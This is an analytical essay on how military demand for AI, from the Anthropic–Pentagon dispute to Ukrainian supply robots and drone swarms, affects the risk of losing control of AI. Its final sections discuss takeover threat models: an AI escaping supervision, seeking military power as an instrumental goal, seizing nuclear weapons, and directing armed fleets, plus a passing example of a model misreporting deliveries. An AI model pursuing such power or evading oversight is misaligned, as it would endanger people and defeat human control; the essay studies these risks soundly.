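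The earlier record doesn't suggest that Anthropic objected to battle management. Lin's account of the negotiations names two restrictions that Anthropic would not drop, and neither is on battle management. In its petition, Anthropic likewise says it agreed to drop all the others, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) lists operational planning, modelling and simulation among the military uses that Anthropic was proud to support. He wrote this on March 5, when the company no longer had a contract to protect but had good reason to look cooperative in court.

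Michael may have meant other restrictions. He was talking partly about contractors, who may use the public version of Claude, which has a stricter usage policy than the military one. Anthropic's military terms had also contained more restrictions before the company offered to drop them. And some battle management systems could assign weapons to targets without a person's approval, which the exception for lethal autonomous warfare would probably cover. None of these would make ordinary battle planning a third exception. In March, according to Semafor, Michael said he did not want Lockheed Martin to design weapons with a model that had Anthropic's "policy bias", but by November he was complaining that Anthropic wouldn't let Lockheed Martin do so.

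The dispute is therefore weak evidence that planning and logistics put pressure on safeguards, because Anthropic was willing to sell Claude for both. There is still an indirect connection, because the Pentagon wants one general model for many jobs and Hegseth's clause goes into every AI contract. A clerk who books cargo space would use Claude on the same terms as a targeting cell, so the most demanding user in the department can set the terms for all the others. The Pentagon could have bought Claude for transport planning alone and left the exceptions in place, but it asked for all uses together.

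### What other developers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over his department. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Fortune reported in March that the agreement was similar to Anthropic's earlier one, and that the Pentagon had brought xAI, Elon Musk's company, into classified work and was trying to do the same with Google. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, had already noted plans to put xAI's model Grok on both classified and unclassified networks. Michael said he wanted to give all the companies "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy.

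A deal like Anthropic's old one is hard to reconcile with a memo that requires developers to allow any lawful use. OpenAI might have accepted the clause and put its limits somewhere else. In a staff memo that leaked in March, Amodei described a "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival on a bad day, and he later apologized for the memo's tone. In principle, software that checks each request could protect people better than a contract, because it works before any harm occurs. Whether OpenAI's does depends on what it blocks and who can switch it off.

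Identical terms have advantages for safety as well as for the Pentagon. A command with several suppliers can switch to another model if it finds a serious fault in one, and Hegseth's memo also tells managers to buy systems whose parts other companies can replace. But the Pentagon can use one company's acceptance of the terms to pressure the next. Henderson warned that Anthropic's presumed replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk becoming a national security threat itself.

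The Pentagon's power has limits. Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, but it kept its two exceptions. In November it went public at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. The episode only partly supports premise 3. The Pentagon got Anthropic to offer to drop most of its military restrictions and can make a further refusal expensive, but there is no sign that the Pentagon changed the Claude that civilians use.

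### Contract, refusals and alignment

Dropping a contractual limit does not change the model, so the added danger comes from uses the limit would have prevented. If Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare in February, a different contract did not change its reliability in March. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two exceptions on Claude Gov and could not directly see how the Pentagon used it, so it would have depended on someone else to report a breach. A military lawyer could still have cited the exceptions to stop a project.

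The effect of retraining a model to refuse less depends on which requests it stops refusing. Suppose military staffs send a model 10,000 requests a day, of which five are unlawful. The original model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the lawful requests and refuses four of the five unlawful ones. After retraining, it wrongly refuses only 0.1 per cent of the lawful requests, but it also refuses only two of the unlawful ones.

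| | Original model | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful requests refused | 200 | 10 |
| Unlawful requests refused | 4 | 2 |
| Unlawful requests answered | 1 | 3 |

The staffs would notice 190 fewer frustrating refusals a day and rightly call this an improvement, but hardly anyone would notice the two extra unlawful plans. If one were a colonel's plan to move two battalions to the capital and surround the legislature, the original model's refusal might have been the only objection. Refusals offer limited protection because the colonel could describe his plan as an exercise, much as models that refused to discuss a nuclear strike went along with it in a game. Even so, they are among the few safeguards that still work when the threat comes from the user.

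A model that never refuses anything is still well aligned with its lawful commander if it does what that commander intends. A badly aligned model might report late deliveries as on time. Armies have good reason to dislike such a model, so here their interests match those of AI safety researchers.

If developers reduce refusals by rewarding a model for complying without comment, the model may also stop pointing out problems, such as a plan that uses the fuel reserved for evacuating the wounded. Developers could instead reward it for stating its objection and then carrying out the order, which is roughly what armies expect of a good staff officer. A buyer who counts only refusals would give both models the same score.

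### Do military buyers raise standards?

There is a good case that military demands push AI developers to make their systems more secure and reliable. A company that wants to handle classified information must undergo checks that most civilian customers never ask for, such as Anthropic's 18 months of vetting. Cloud services for sensitive government data must meet demanding security standards, which also make it harder to steal a model. Militaries also have a strong reason to demand reliable software, because failures can kill their soldiers.

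Armed forces have also paid for research on assurance, which means producing evidence that a system will behave as its users expect. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA funded work on AI that can explain its outputs. A later programme, GARD, dealt with inputs designed to fool AI systems, and its researchers released software that anyone can use to test a model against them. Civilian developers have the same problem, but an army has a stronger reason to work on it because its enemies will try to fool its systems.

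American law generally prevents a major weapons programme from moving beyond limited production until it has completed realistic operational tests. A Pentagon directive requires rigorous testing of autonomous weapons. States that have joined the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal. The United States has not joined, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

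These rules suit planning software poorly. Legislators wrote them with aircraft and missiles in mind, which change little for years, while Hegseth wants new models every time a developer releases one. A tool that only recommends a convoy route may not count as a weapon. The Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that rest only on a directive, so Congress could protect the testing of planning software by requiring it by statute.

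In May 2025, Hegseth cut the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon office best placed to insist on tests, by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. The office oversees tests of major systems and reports to Congress. Testing continues because the armed services run most of the tests themselves, but fewer independent people now check whether it is good enough. The memo's incentives also favor deployment over testing. Project leaders report every month on how fast they deploy AI, and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and its effect on missions. Usage is easy to count, but it doesn't show whether a system's output is correct.

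Military buyers probably raise standards for security and resistance to attack more than for the quality of plans. One reason is that developers may never hear about a bad plan. Claude Gov includes a monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score, but the tool can't intervene and Anthropic can't see the scores. This arrangement is understandable given the need for secrecy, but it keeps evidence of failures from the engineers who could correct them. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Suppliers can report only the incidents they know about, so such a law would work better if military commands also had to tell a supplier when its model got a plan badly wrong.

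## Why militaries want AI that acts in the physical world

Armed forces buy planning software for its physical results. A platoon that has run out of water gains nothing from a plan until the water arrives. The argument's fourth premise is that armed forces will therefore connect planning systems to machines.

### Why a fast planner is not enough

Suppose a platoon near the front radios for supplies. The table shows how long delivery takes with and without planning software, and with a supply robot instead of a pickup truck (the times are invented).

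| Step | Staff and a pickup | Software and a pickup | Software and a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the run | 4 hours | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Find and brief a crew | 3 hours | 3 hours | none |
| Load | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Travel | 1 hour | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 9 hours | 5 hours 1 minute | 3 hours 1 minute |

The software saves almost four hours of planning and leaves about a minute. Cutting that minute to six seconds would save only another 54 seconds. To get supplies sooner, a commander has to reduce the time that people and vehicles take. The robot does this even though it travels at half the pickup's speed.

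Crews are also scarce and vulnerable. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how, in the war with Russia, large trucks carry supplies to distribution points well behind the front, progressively smaller vehicles take them further, and soldiers carry the last loads on foot. Enemy drones watch for this pattern. In 2024, the Ukrainian General Staff used a model to estimate that systematic use of ground robots could reduce losses in the units they support by up to 30 per cent, which helps explain military interest in them.

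A robot that a soldier drives by radio already keeps the crew out of danger without AI. The main reason to add AI is to let the robot keep driving when its radio link is jammed. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that jamming, bad weather or terrain can interrupt a radio link. Jamming doesn't affect a fibre-optic cable, but the cable limits how far the robot can go, and a blast can cut it. A robot that drives itself needs neither a radio link nor a cable.

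Armies also want to use cheap machines in large numbers. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program is meant to deliver 340,000 attack drones by January 2028 for $1.1 billion, according to Swarm Defense (2026), one of the companies competing in it. That is about $3,200 per drone, much less than it costs to employ an operator for a year. If every drone needs its own operator, the number of operators limits how many drones an army can fly at once, so the later phases of the programme require one person to control several.

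### One supply run, four arrangements

Suppose the platoon needs 250 kilograms of water and ammunition from a depot 18 kilometres away. The planning software recommends a track across an open field because its map shows no mines there. The map is a day old, and an enemy drone dropped mines on the track overnight.

If the software only advises, it shows a sergeant at the depot the track and a slower route through a wood. She phones the unit next to the track, learns that it lost a pickup there at dawn, and chooses the slower route, so one phone call is enough to catch the software's mistake.

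The software might instead send orders to people. The sergeant approves a delivery by noon, and the software picks the route, writes the order and sends it to a driver. She may never look at the route, but the driver sees the burnt-out pickup, stops and asks for another way round. He could also refuse to go. The driver now checks the route instead of someone at headquarters, so the check depends on a tired private's willingness to question an order.

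When the software tasks a robot, it sends the same order as a list of coordinates. A remote operator may notice the wrecked pickup on video. A robot that steers itself might treat it as an obstacle, go round it and hit a mine. Losing a robot is much better than losing a driver. But the software can task 40 robots in less time than the sergeant's phone call took. They would all rely on the same outdated map, and she could recall them only while the link worked.

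A robot that plans for itself receives an aim, such as delivering water and ammunition, and works out the route. If jamming cuts the link on the way and the robot reaches a crater, it has to turn back, wait or cross a farm, and nobody can overrule its choice. It may drive past a wounded soldier because its instructions mention only the delivery. Until the link returns, people control it only through the aim and limits they set before it left.

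One such limit might be an instruction to return after 20 minutes without contact. This would usually restore control quickly, but it would also let the enemy stop every delivery by jamming for 20 minutes. Commanders would soon want, for good military reasons, to relax or remove the limit.

When a robot is carrying 250 kilograms of water, the worst outcome is still fairly small. But the system that assigns it a delivery could also assign it a target. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (2026) describes Ukrainian developers treating each vehicle as a universal carrier for supplies, radar, missiles or mortars. An army that connects its planning system to supply robots has therefore done much of the work of connecting it to armed ones.

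### DARPA's races

The American military wanted driverless vehicles long before it had AI that could draw up a plan from a written order. In 2000, Congress set a goal of having a third of ground combat vehicles operate without crews by 2015. DARPA, which had paid for a driverless scout vehicle in the 1980s, tried to speed up development by offering prizes.

In March 2004, DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest, with nobody on board or steering by radio. No vehicle finished. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over seven miles before getting stuck. DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again in October 2005. Five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours. For the last contest, in November 2007, DARPA built a mock town on a closed air base in California. The vehicles had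 to obey traffic rules and cope with other cars over about 60 miles. Six of the eleven finalists finished, and Carnegie Mellon won.

The teams went from near-total failure in the first race to success in the second, 19 months later. By then they had better sensors, had practised on desert roads, and made more use of software that learned to recognize drivable ground. One entrant, who ran a loudspeaker company, later built a spinning laser scanner that most of the 2007 finishers used. Developers of civilian driverless cars then adopted it widely.

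DARPA paid out $5.5 million in contest prizes and also gave some teams development money. In October 2024, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's driverless car project, raised $5.6 billion in one funding round, about a thousand times the prize money. DARPA's contests probably brought civilian self-driving forward by some years because they gave engineers a common test, publicity and a reason to work together. Turning the results into a dependable taxi then took civilian money.

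The Army benefited much less. When the 2015 target date passed, it had hardly any crewless combat vehicles in service. Bidochko notes that two of the Army's large robot efforts, Future Combat Systems and the Robotic Combat Vehicle, stalled over cost or survivability. In this case, military demand started work that mainly changed civilian technology.

### Supply robots in Ukraine

The best evidence from a real war comes from Ukraine, where supply robots are in daily service. Its forces logged just over 2,900 ground-robot missions in November 2025, according to News Anyway. *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026) reports 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 19,969 in July. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 in October, more than ten times the November 2025 figure. The number of units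 using the robots roughly doubled between January and May 2026, from 117 to 230, according to *UGVs have carried out more than 50,000 evacuation and delivery missions* (2026).

Some of the growth in these counts may come from better record-keeping. Units earn points for each successful mission and can spend them on equipment, which rewards them for recording every trip as well as for using robots. Bidochko says a digital system verifies completed missions, which should prevent most invented ones. The totals also don't distinguish short trips from long ones.

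Most of the robots' work is logistics. In one brigade that Bidochko describes, about 19 of every 20 robot tasks involve supplies or evacuation, and only 2 per cent involve combat. Its robots delivered 30 tons a month in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. Ground robots carry 200 to 300 kilograms on a run, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). If every mission in October had delivered 250 kilograms, the total would be about 7,850 tonnes, or 250 tonnes a day, which a dozen or so large trucks could carry. The robots matter because they cross ground that trucks can't cross safely.

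Robots also let commanders continue a mission after losses they would not accept among human crews. One Ukrainian soldier spent 33 days trapped near Russian positions. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him out after a journey of 64 kilometres.

People still drive most military ground robots. Bidochko cites an estimate by the head of Ark Robotics, a robot maker, that no more than 1 per cent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous. Most of the others that sellers call autonomous follow set paths or avoid simple obstacles, while operators make the important decisions. RAND also concludes that ground robots are mostly remote-controlled and so don't drastically reduce the number of soldiers an army needs. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, a team of soldiers typically has to supervise and support each mission. Remote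 driving is also hard. A former American bomb-disposal operator writes for the Modern War Institute that he spent nearly forty minutes inching his robot forward on one mission in Afghanistan.

A remote-controlled fleet depends on its connection to its operators. Early robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but robots on supply runs now travel 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone, at no more than 15 kilometres an hour. Crews switch between radio, cables, aerial relays and the Starlink satellite network. Since the middle of 2026, Russia has used new equipment to jam the Starlink frequencies. Russian units have also had connection problems. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink* reports, citing a Ukrainian commander, that soldiers now walk beside many Russian robots to operate them, which exposes people to the danger the robots were meant to remove.

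Ukrainian developers are therefore trying to make the robots less dependent on the link. In October 2026, a National Guard regiment announced that an AI system had driven a supply robot for 93 per cent of a 20-kilometre route, according to *93% of route without operator*. Another vehicle had first scanned the route with lasers to build a three-dimensional model. The supply robot then followed the model, using its cameras to detect the road and obstacles. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* wrongly describes the same trip as "without human intervention", although an operator took over for 1.4 kilometres.

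The regiment called the mission the first of its kind in combat. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports a similar claim by Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, which had earlier described a mission it ran in the summer as "maybe" the world's first. Both accounts come from people with a stake in the technology. A robot can also navigate a route that another vehicle has just scanned more easily than one that a shell has just changed.

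The regiment's battalion commander wants the operator to stop driving and become a "dispatcher" who watches several robots. If each robot needs help at random for 7 per cent of its travel time, a dispatcher with five robots would have two or more needing help at once about 4 per cent of the time. With ten robots, this rises to about 15 per cent. But trouble in war isn't random. A jammer could leave all ten robots needing help at once, and the dispatcher might not be able to reach any of them. A fleet that relies on a few dispatchers therefore needs machines that can operate without help when under attack, which is also when mistakes do the most harm.

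Ukraine's Delta platform already plans and tracks ground-robot missions together with those of aircraft and boats. In most cases, though, a person still carries out the plan by steering the machine with a joystick. A better autopilot could replace that person without requiring a new link between the planning software and the machine.

### Swarms that take orders

The United States has announced more than it has put into service. Swarm Forge, a project in the Department of War's January strategy, brings military units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with AI. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the organizers received 133 submissions for a five-day event in Florida in June and chose 25 companies to demonstrate or observe. Each company receives a contract to continue, but that doesn't guarantee that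 soldiers will use its product.

The same strategy says that Agent Network should cover everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.) Palantir, which helps supply Agent Network, was also among the 25 companies. This suggests that the Pentagon may connect planning agents to machines, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done so.

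Language models can already turn ordinary sentences into tasks for a machine. In 2023, Microsoft researchers gave ChatGPT a short list of commands that a drone could follow, such as taking off or flying to a position. ChatGPT combined these into programs, which the researchers used to fly a real drone. In February 2026, Wired described a demonstration by Scout AI, another of the Swarm Forge companies. A large model interpreted a written order to destroy a truck, then passed tasks to smaller models on a ground vehicle and two armed drones. The drones found the truck and blew it up. The company arranged the test itself, on a range with no jamming and no enemy hiding among civilians.

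A Pentagon contest aims for the same thing on a larger scale. It offers $100 million for software that turns spoken orders into coordinated action by many machines, and xAI is among the competitors, according to TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones*. TechRadar notes that real swarming remains largely unproven in combat. Drones in a real swarm would share information and divide up the work again after losses, whereas those in a light show follow preprogrammed routes. Swarm Defense, which grew out of a drone-show company, claims that its software lets one person control thousands of drones without collisions. That would be useful, but avoiding collisions is much easier than deciding which drone should scout and which should attack.

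Buying simple drones is going faster. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, reports that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 from the winners of its second contest. Swarms are at an earlier stage. Peck (2026), in *US Air Force seeks ‘rapidly deployable’ drone swarms for base security*, reports that in September 2026 the Air Force was still looking for AI-controlled swarms to protect its bases. Later that month, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of robots across the armed forces. The command needs legislation and has a target date of October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. The Pentagon's main drone programme was also still waiting for Congress to approve most of its fiscal 2027 funding.

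Chinese programmes are harder to judge, since outsiders see mostly displays and purchase notices. The Chinese military showed driverless ground vehicles and uncrewed aircraft at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The following month, Reuters reported that Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, had unveiled a vehicle that uses a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Reuters also found a 2024 military tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs, but could not confirm that anyone had supplied them. These are signs of intent, but they don't show whether Chinese supply units can already send robots across contested ground, as Ukrainian units regularly do.

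### A robot economy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks military competition could eventually produce far more machines than any current programme. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, he described a scenario in which AI systems have automated AI research and become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people. These systems would run in data centres, and their main limitation would be that they couldn't act directly on the physical world, so they, or the company that owned them, would invest in robots.

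Kokotajlo expects people to do the early work. The company could hire millions of unskilled workers, and the AI would coach each of them through a phone, telling them which part goes where. It could also buy car factories and convert them, because cars and robots use similar parts and materials. The factories would make humanoid, industrial, mining and construction robots, which would then build more factories. He thinks this could go about five times as fast as American industry's mobilization in the Second World War. Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run went from open farmland in 1941 to making roughly a bomber an hour in 1944. At five times that pace, the same process would take about seven months.

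Once robots did most of the work, growth could be faster still. He argues that a robot economy that doubles every few weeks must be physically possible, because grass doubles that fast with sunlight and a little water. An economy with 100,000 robots would have about 100 million in ten years if it doubled every year, or in about seven months if it doubled every three weeks.

Whoever built such an economy first would gain huge economic and military advantages, so a government that expected its rival to try would be afraid to wait. War has made governments convert factories before, and Ukraine shows that this can still happen quickly. It has more than 200 robot manufacturers, and by August 2026 its defence ministry had signed contracts for over 22,000 ground robots that year, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025. But most of these are simple, remotely driven vehicles, and Ukraine began from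 a low base.

The comparison with grass only gives an upper limit, as Kokotajlo acknowledges. Grass gets what it needs from the air and soil around it, but a robot contains motors, bearings, chips and magnets from many suppliers. If magnet output can double only once a year, the number of robots will also double only once a year after magnet stocks run out, even if output of every other part can double each month. A superintelligent engineer might design a motor that doesn't need the magnet, so the disagreement is partly about how often clever design can get round a shortage, which nobody can yet test with such an engineer.

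Military logistics also plays a limited part in this argument. A robot economy would be a huge logistics problem, because ore, parts, power and workers would all have to arrive in the right order, and armed forces would have useful experience. But Kokotajlo's scenario starts with a breakthrough in AI research, and a company could want the robots purely for profit. Military rivalry would mostly affect how soon and how carelessly people built them.

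### What slows or weakens the incentive

Hardware is the most immediate obstacle. A planning tool can reach thousands of users in a day, but every robot needs batteries, spare parts and someone who can repair it in the field. One brigade working with Tencore reported losing two to five ground robots a day. Many cost far more than a small drone, and UNIAN puts their prices at up to $64,000. An army fighting at home can replace them from nearby factories. An American force overseas would have to ship robots, spares and repair crews across an ocean, so robots that shorten the last part of the supply route would add work to the rest of it.

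Terrain is a problem for uncrewed ground vehicles. RUSI's *Uncrewed Ground Systems*, a British study from 2023, found a significant gap between the ideal uses of these machines and what they could do. Ukraine has since shown that machines with many faults are still worth having on a known route, but it may have to alter difficult ground to suit them. A Ukrainian charity director told the Lowy Institute that trenches will need to be wider and smoother so that robots can get through. *The Road Ahead Is Unmanned* (Luber and Navas, 2025) argues that driverless ground vehicles can redefine American military logistics. That may be right, but an army that has to rebuild its trenches, schools and repair shops around a machine will need years to do it.

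Combat losses can temporarily reverse adoption. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, reports a Ukrainian claim that losses of these robots are forcing Russia to send troops and armoured vehicles on supply runs again. The claim needs caution, because the Ukrainian General Staff counted only 3,213 robot losses since 2022, fewer than the 4,000 claimed for 2026 alone.

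Militaries may also adopt AI first in cyber operations, as Scharre expects, because AI already runs on computer networks. He told Rodriguez that malware already copies itself and takes over computing resources without human help, although people still have to adapt it. An AI agent that attacks a network needs no fuel or physical recovery, so armed forces may give AI more independence in cyberspace well before they trust it with a convoy. If so, the most serious early accidents with military AI might not involve robots.

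But troops would still need water and other supplies, so success in cyberspace would not remove the demand for supply robots. It might give militaries another reason to want robots that can work alone, because if AI makes it easier to break into networks, a robot that depends on a constant link becomes easier to stop or steal.

The strongest objection to premise 5 is that civilians want machines like these too. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot and that a new AI model was coordinating the robots' movements through its warehouses. No army has used a planner to direct machines on that scale. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid driverless rides a week in the spring of 2025. Its cars made about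 eight times as many trips in one week as Ukraine's robots did in their record month.

The Pentagon seems to accept this order of events. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) notes that under the strategy, the military follows private developers and fills gaps in what they build, whereas it developed GPS itself. Companies would therefore connect capable models to warehouses, cars and factory robots even if no army did, which makes *R*₀ larger.

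Armies want robots that can keep working after losing contact with their operators, an ability with a smaller civilian market. A warehouse robot that loses its connection can stop, as its owner would prefer, and a driverless taxi can pull over. A military supply robot that stops in an open field will probably be destroyed, so its owner wants it to carry on without satellite navigation, through terrain that an enemy has deliberately changed. A few civilian robots have similar needs. NASA's Mars rovers, for example, plan their own way around rocks because radio signals take several minutes to reach them, but there are very few rovers and they face no enemy. Ukraine alone wants tens of thousands of robots that can continue or return after losing contact. If this ability becomes cheap and common, it will probably be because of demand from military supply units.

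## Whether military use makes losing control of AI more likely

People would lose control of an AI system only if it acted against their interests and they couldn't stop it. A supply robot that drives on after losing its radio link doesn't count, because it is still doing what its commander wanted. The extreme case of losing control is a takeover, in which AI systems would gain so much power that no government could remove them. Some people who work on AI safety think military use hardly affects the chance of a takeover. Others expect large robot armies to make a takeover moderately easier. A few think military AI reduces the danger, because an early disaster could frighten governments into regulating it.

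### Does a takeover need an army?

An AI system able to overpower humanity would probably not need military robots. It could break into computers, pay or persuade people to help it, and set governments against one another. Its advantage over people would be so large that losing any one of these means would barely affect the outcome.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works out detailed scenarios for superhuman AI, argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast that by the time an AI is piloting robots to shoot people, or has seized territory, it has already done many things its operators never allowed. They would presumably have stopped it if they had noticed, so it must have escaped their supervision earlier. Shulman therefore puts much more emphasis on cyber attacks, and if he is right, the decisive failure happens on computers well before an AI uses robots as weapons.

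Military use could change that order. If an army has authorized a planning system to direct armed vehicles, the system can take control of them without breaking any rule. Its first forbidden act might be the attack itself, which would leave people much less to notice beforehand. Shulman's point is therefore strongest for an army that keeps its planning software separate from its weapons.

Another argument that military use doesn't matter is that armed forces used to want AI with much narrower abilities than the kind that most worries safety researchers. That kind can learn almost any subject, carry out long plans and help to build better AI. Armed forces wanted tools such as software that finds trucks in drone video. Such software can kill people by mistake, but it can't make long-term plans, copy itself or repair itself, so it is hard to see how it could end up in charge.

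That description of military AI is out of date. Transcom's staff use language models to read cables, Claude has helped Maven's users analyse intelligence, and Hegseth wants every new model within 30 days of its release. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a personal post by an OpenAI employee, suggests that not everyone at the companies welcomes this. The employee would rather OpenAI worked on science, healthcare, education or even ordinary commercial products before anything related to weapons or spying.

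But the companies built these models mainly for civilians, so the armed forces are using dangerous general abilities more than they are creating them. The main exceptions are the ability to keep working without contact and the extra practice at deception that war planning might give the models. The claim that military AI is narrow is wrong, but it is still mostly true that military demand isn't what produces general AI.

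Armed machines depend on logistics for fuel or batteries, ammunition, spare parts and repair. The Ukrainian brigade that reported losing two to five ground robots a day would use up a fleet of 100 in 20 to 50 days without replacements. If an armed fleet turned against its owners, they could refuse to supply it, and small drones would run out of power within hours. But this works only while people do the supplying. If the same planning system also schedules the fuel, sends out the supply robots and orders the parts, it controls much of the supply that people could otherwise cut off. People would still run the factories and could destroy the depots, but automating a depot might still help a takeover more than adding another armed drone would.

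Military use might also be a warning sign without being a cause. If governments let machines make decisions when lives are at stake, their promises to keep people in charge of other AI become harder to believe. That would be a reason to raise estimates of both *R*, the actual risk, and *R*₀, the risk without military use, because the pressure that led governments to delegate would still exist if armies stopped using AI.

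### Why an AI might want weapons

AI researchers such as Stephen Omohundro have argued that systems with very different goals would share some intermediate ones. Whether its goal is to cure cancer or make paperclips, a system can achieve more if nobody switches it off and it has more resources. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, add military power to these intermediate goals. They argue that an AI whose goals cover the whole Earth will come into conflict with its creators, with governments, and with other teams and their AI systems, and will need some means of defeating them even if its goal is to help people. They count anything that can kill opponents or change their will without negotiation as such a means, including computer viruses as well as tanks.

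Turchin and Denkenberger are especially concerned about AI that is not yet superintelligent. A superintelligence might disarm everyone with little violence, but an earlier system with rivals close behind would have less time and skill, and they expect it to choose simple and brutal plans, such as provoking a nuclear war. They estimate that if 1,000 teams each succeeded at a random moment within the same year, the second AI would arrive around eight hours after the first, although they concede that most real teams work on narrow AI. They also cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks an AI would avoid building its own arsenal because people would see it, and might seize existing nuclear weapons instead.

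Turchin and Denkenberger also expect military projects to have an advantage. An AI that turned on its creators early would have to escape and improve itself at the same time. Escaping is easier for a small program that watches the outside world, whereas self-improvement takes time and a larger program. An AI whose owners wanted it to gain power would not have to escape, and Turchin and Denkenberger think such owners would most likely be military. In that case, people would lose control only after they had helped the system become powerful.

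This argument depends heavily on the AI having goals without limits. A planner whose only goal is to deliver 2,400 tonnes by Friday has a reason to secure fuel this week but not to conquer the world. Nobody has shown that training on such tasks produces unlimited goals. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledge that armed forces rarely pay for basic research and that companies and universities lead the AI race. But they expect governments to take over a promising technology and speed up its development, as happened with nuclear weapons in the 1940s. So far, the Pentagon has mostly bought models that companies had already built.

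Present-day weapons are a more limited danger. Maas and colleagues concluded in 2023 that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, given their cost and the number that armies could make. Even if each of the 340,000 attack drones the Pentagon has planned killed one person, the total would be about a third of the million deaths in their definition of a global catastrophe. They consider AI combined with nuclear weapons significantly more dangerous and describe six ways it could make nuclear escalation more likely. Founders Pledge calls autonomous weapons a "threat multiplier", meaning that they make other dangers worse. AI takeover is one of those dangers, because a system too weak to win a war might still be able to threaten one.

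### How much armed machines would add

Some invented numbers help to locate the disagreement. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI systems will attempt a takeover. Strong systems succeed 60 per cent of the time, whether or not armies have armed machines that an AI could direct. Weak systems succeed 5 per cent of the time without such machines and 25 per cent of the time with them. If 40 per cent of attempts come from weak systems, the chance of a takeover without the machines is

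0.1 × (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 3.8 per cent.

Replacing 0.05 with 0.25 gives 4.6 per cent.

| | 40% of attempts come from weak systems | 90% come from weak systems |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover risk without armed machines | 3.8% | 1.05% |
| Takeover risk with armed machines | 4.6% | 2.85% |
| Increase in percentage points | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Armed robots raise the risk by about a fifth in one case and almost triple it in the other. The increase comes only from the weak systems, since the strong ones do equally well with or without the robots. People who think armed robots make no difference may therefore agree with everyone else about robots but expect any AI that attempts a takeover to be strong. When most attempts come from weak systems, the total risk is lower but military use adds more to it, so people who are fairly optimistic about AI may have more reason to worry about its military use.

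The 25 per cent success rate applies only if the AI can give the machines orders. If only a quarter of the weak systems could do this, weak systems as a whole would succeed 10 per cent of the time (0.25 × 25 + 0.75 × 5). With 40 per cent of attempts coming from weak systems, the total risk would rise from 3.8 to 4.0 per cent instead of 4.6. Most of the added danger in this model therefore comes from connecting the machines to general planning systems rather than from buying them.

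The model keeps the chance of an attempt fixed, but a system that is unlikely to try when it expects a 5 per cent chance of success might try when it expects a 25 per cent chance. If armed machines doubled the number of attempts by weak systems, the risk would rise to 5.6 per cent. The model also leaves out the harm from failed attempts. In the version with armed machines where 40 per cent of attempts come from weak systems, there is a 5.4 per cent chance of a failed attempt, which could still kill a great many people.

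Armed machines might also help people defend themselves against a takeover. This benefit would cancel the extra danger from weak systems if it reduced the success rate of takeover attempts by strong systems from 60 per cent to about 47 per cent. If robots with fairly modest AI were good enough for defence, governments might also feel less need to build more powerful systems, though a government with a good robot army would probably still worry that a rival's robots had better AI.

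### Would an accident help?

Some people think military AI could reduce the risk of takeover by causing a disaster that everyone can see. They believe strict international regulation is the best protection against advanced AI, and that politicians won't agree to it until AI has done obvious harm. A military accident that killed thousands might persuade politicians to agree. People who make this argument generally don't want such an accident, and would prefer a harmless demonstration.

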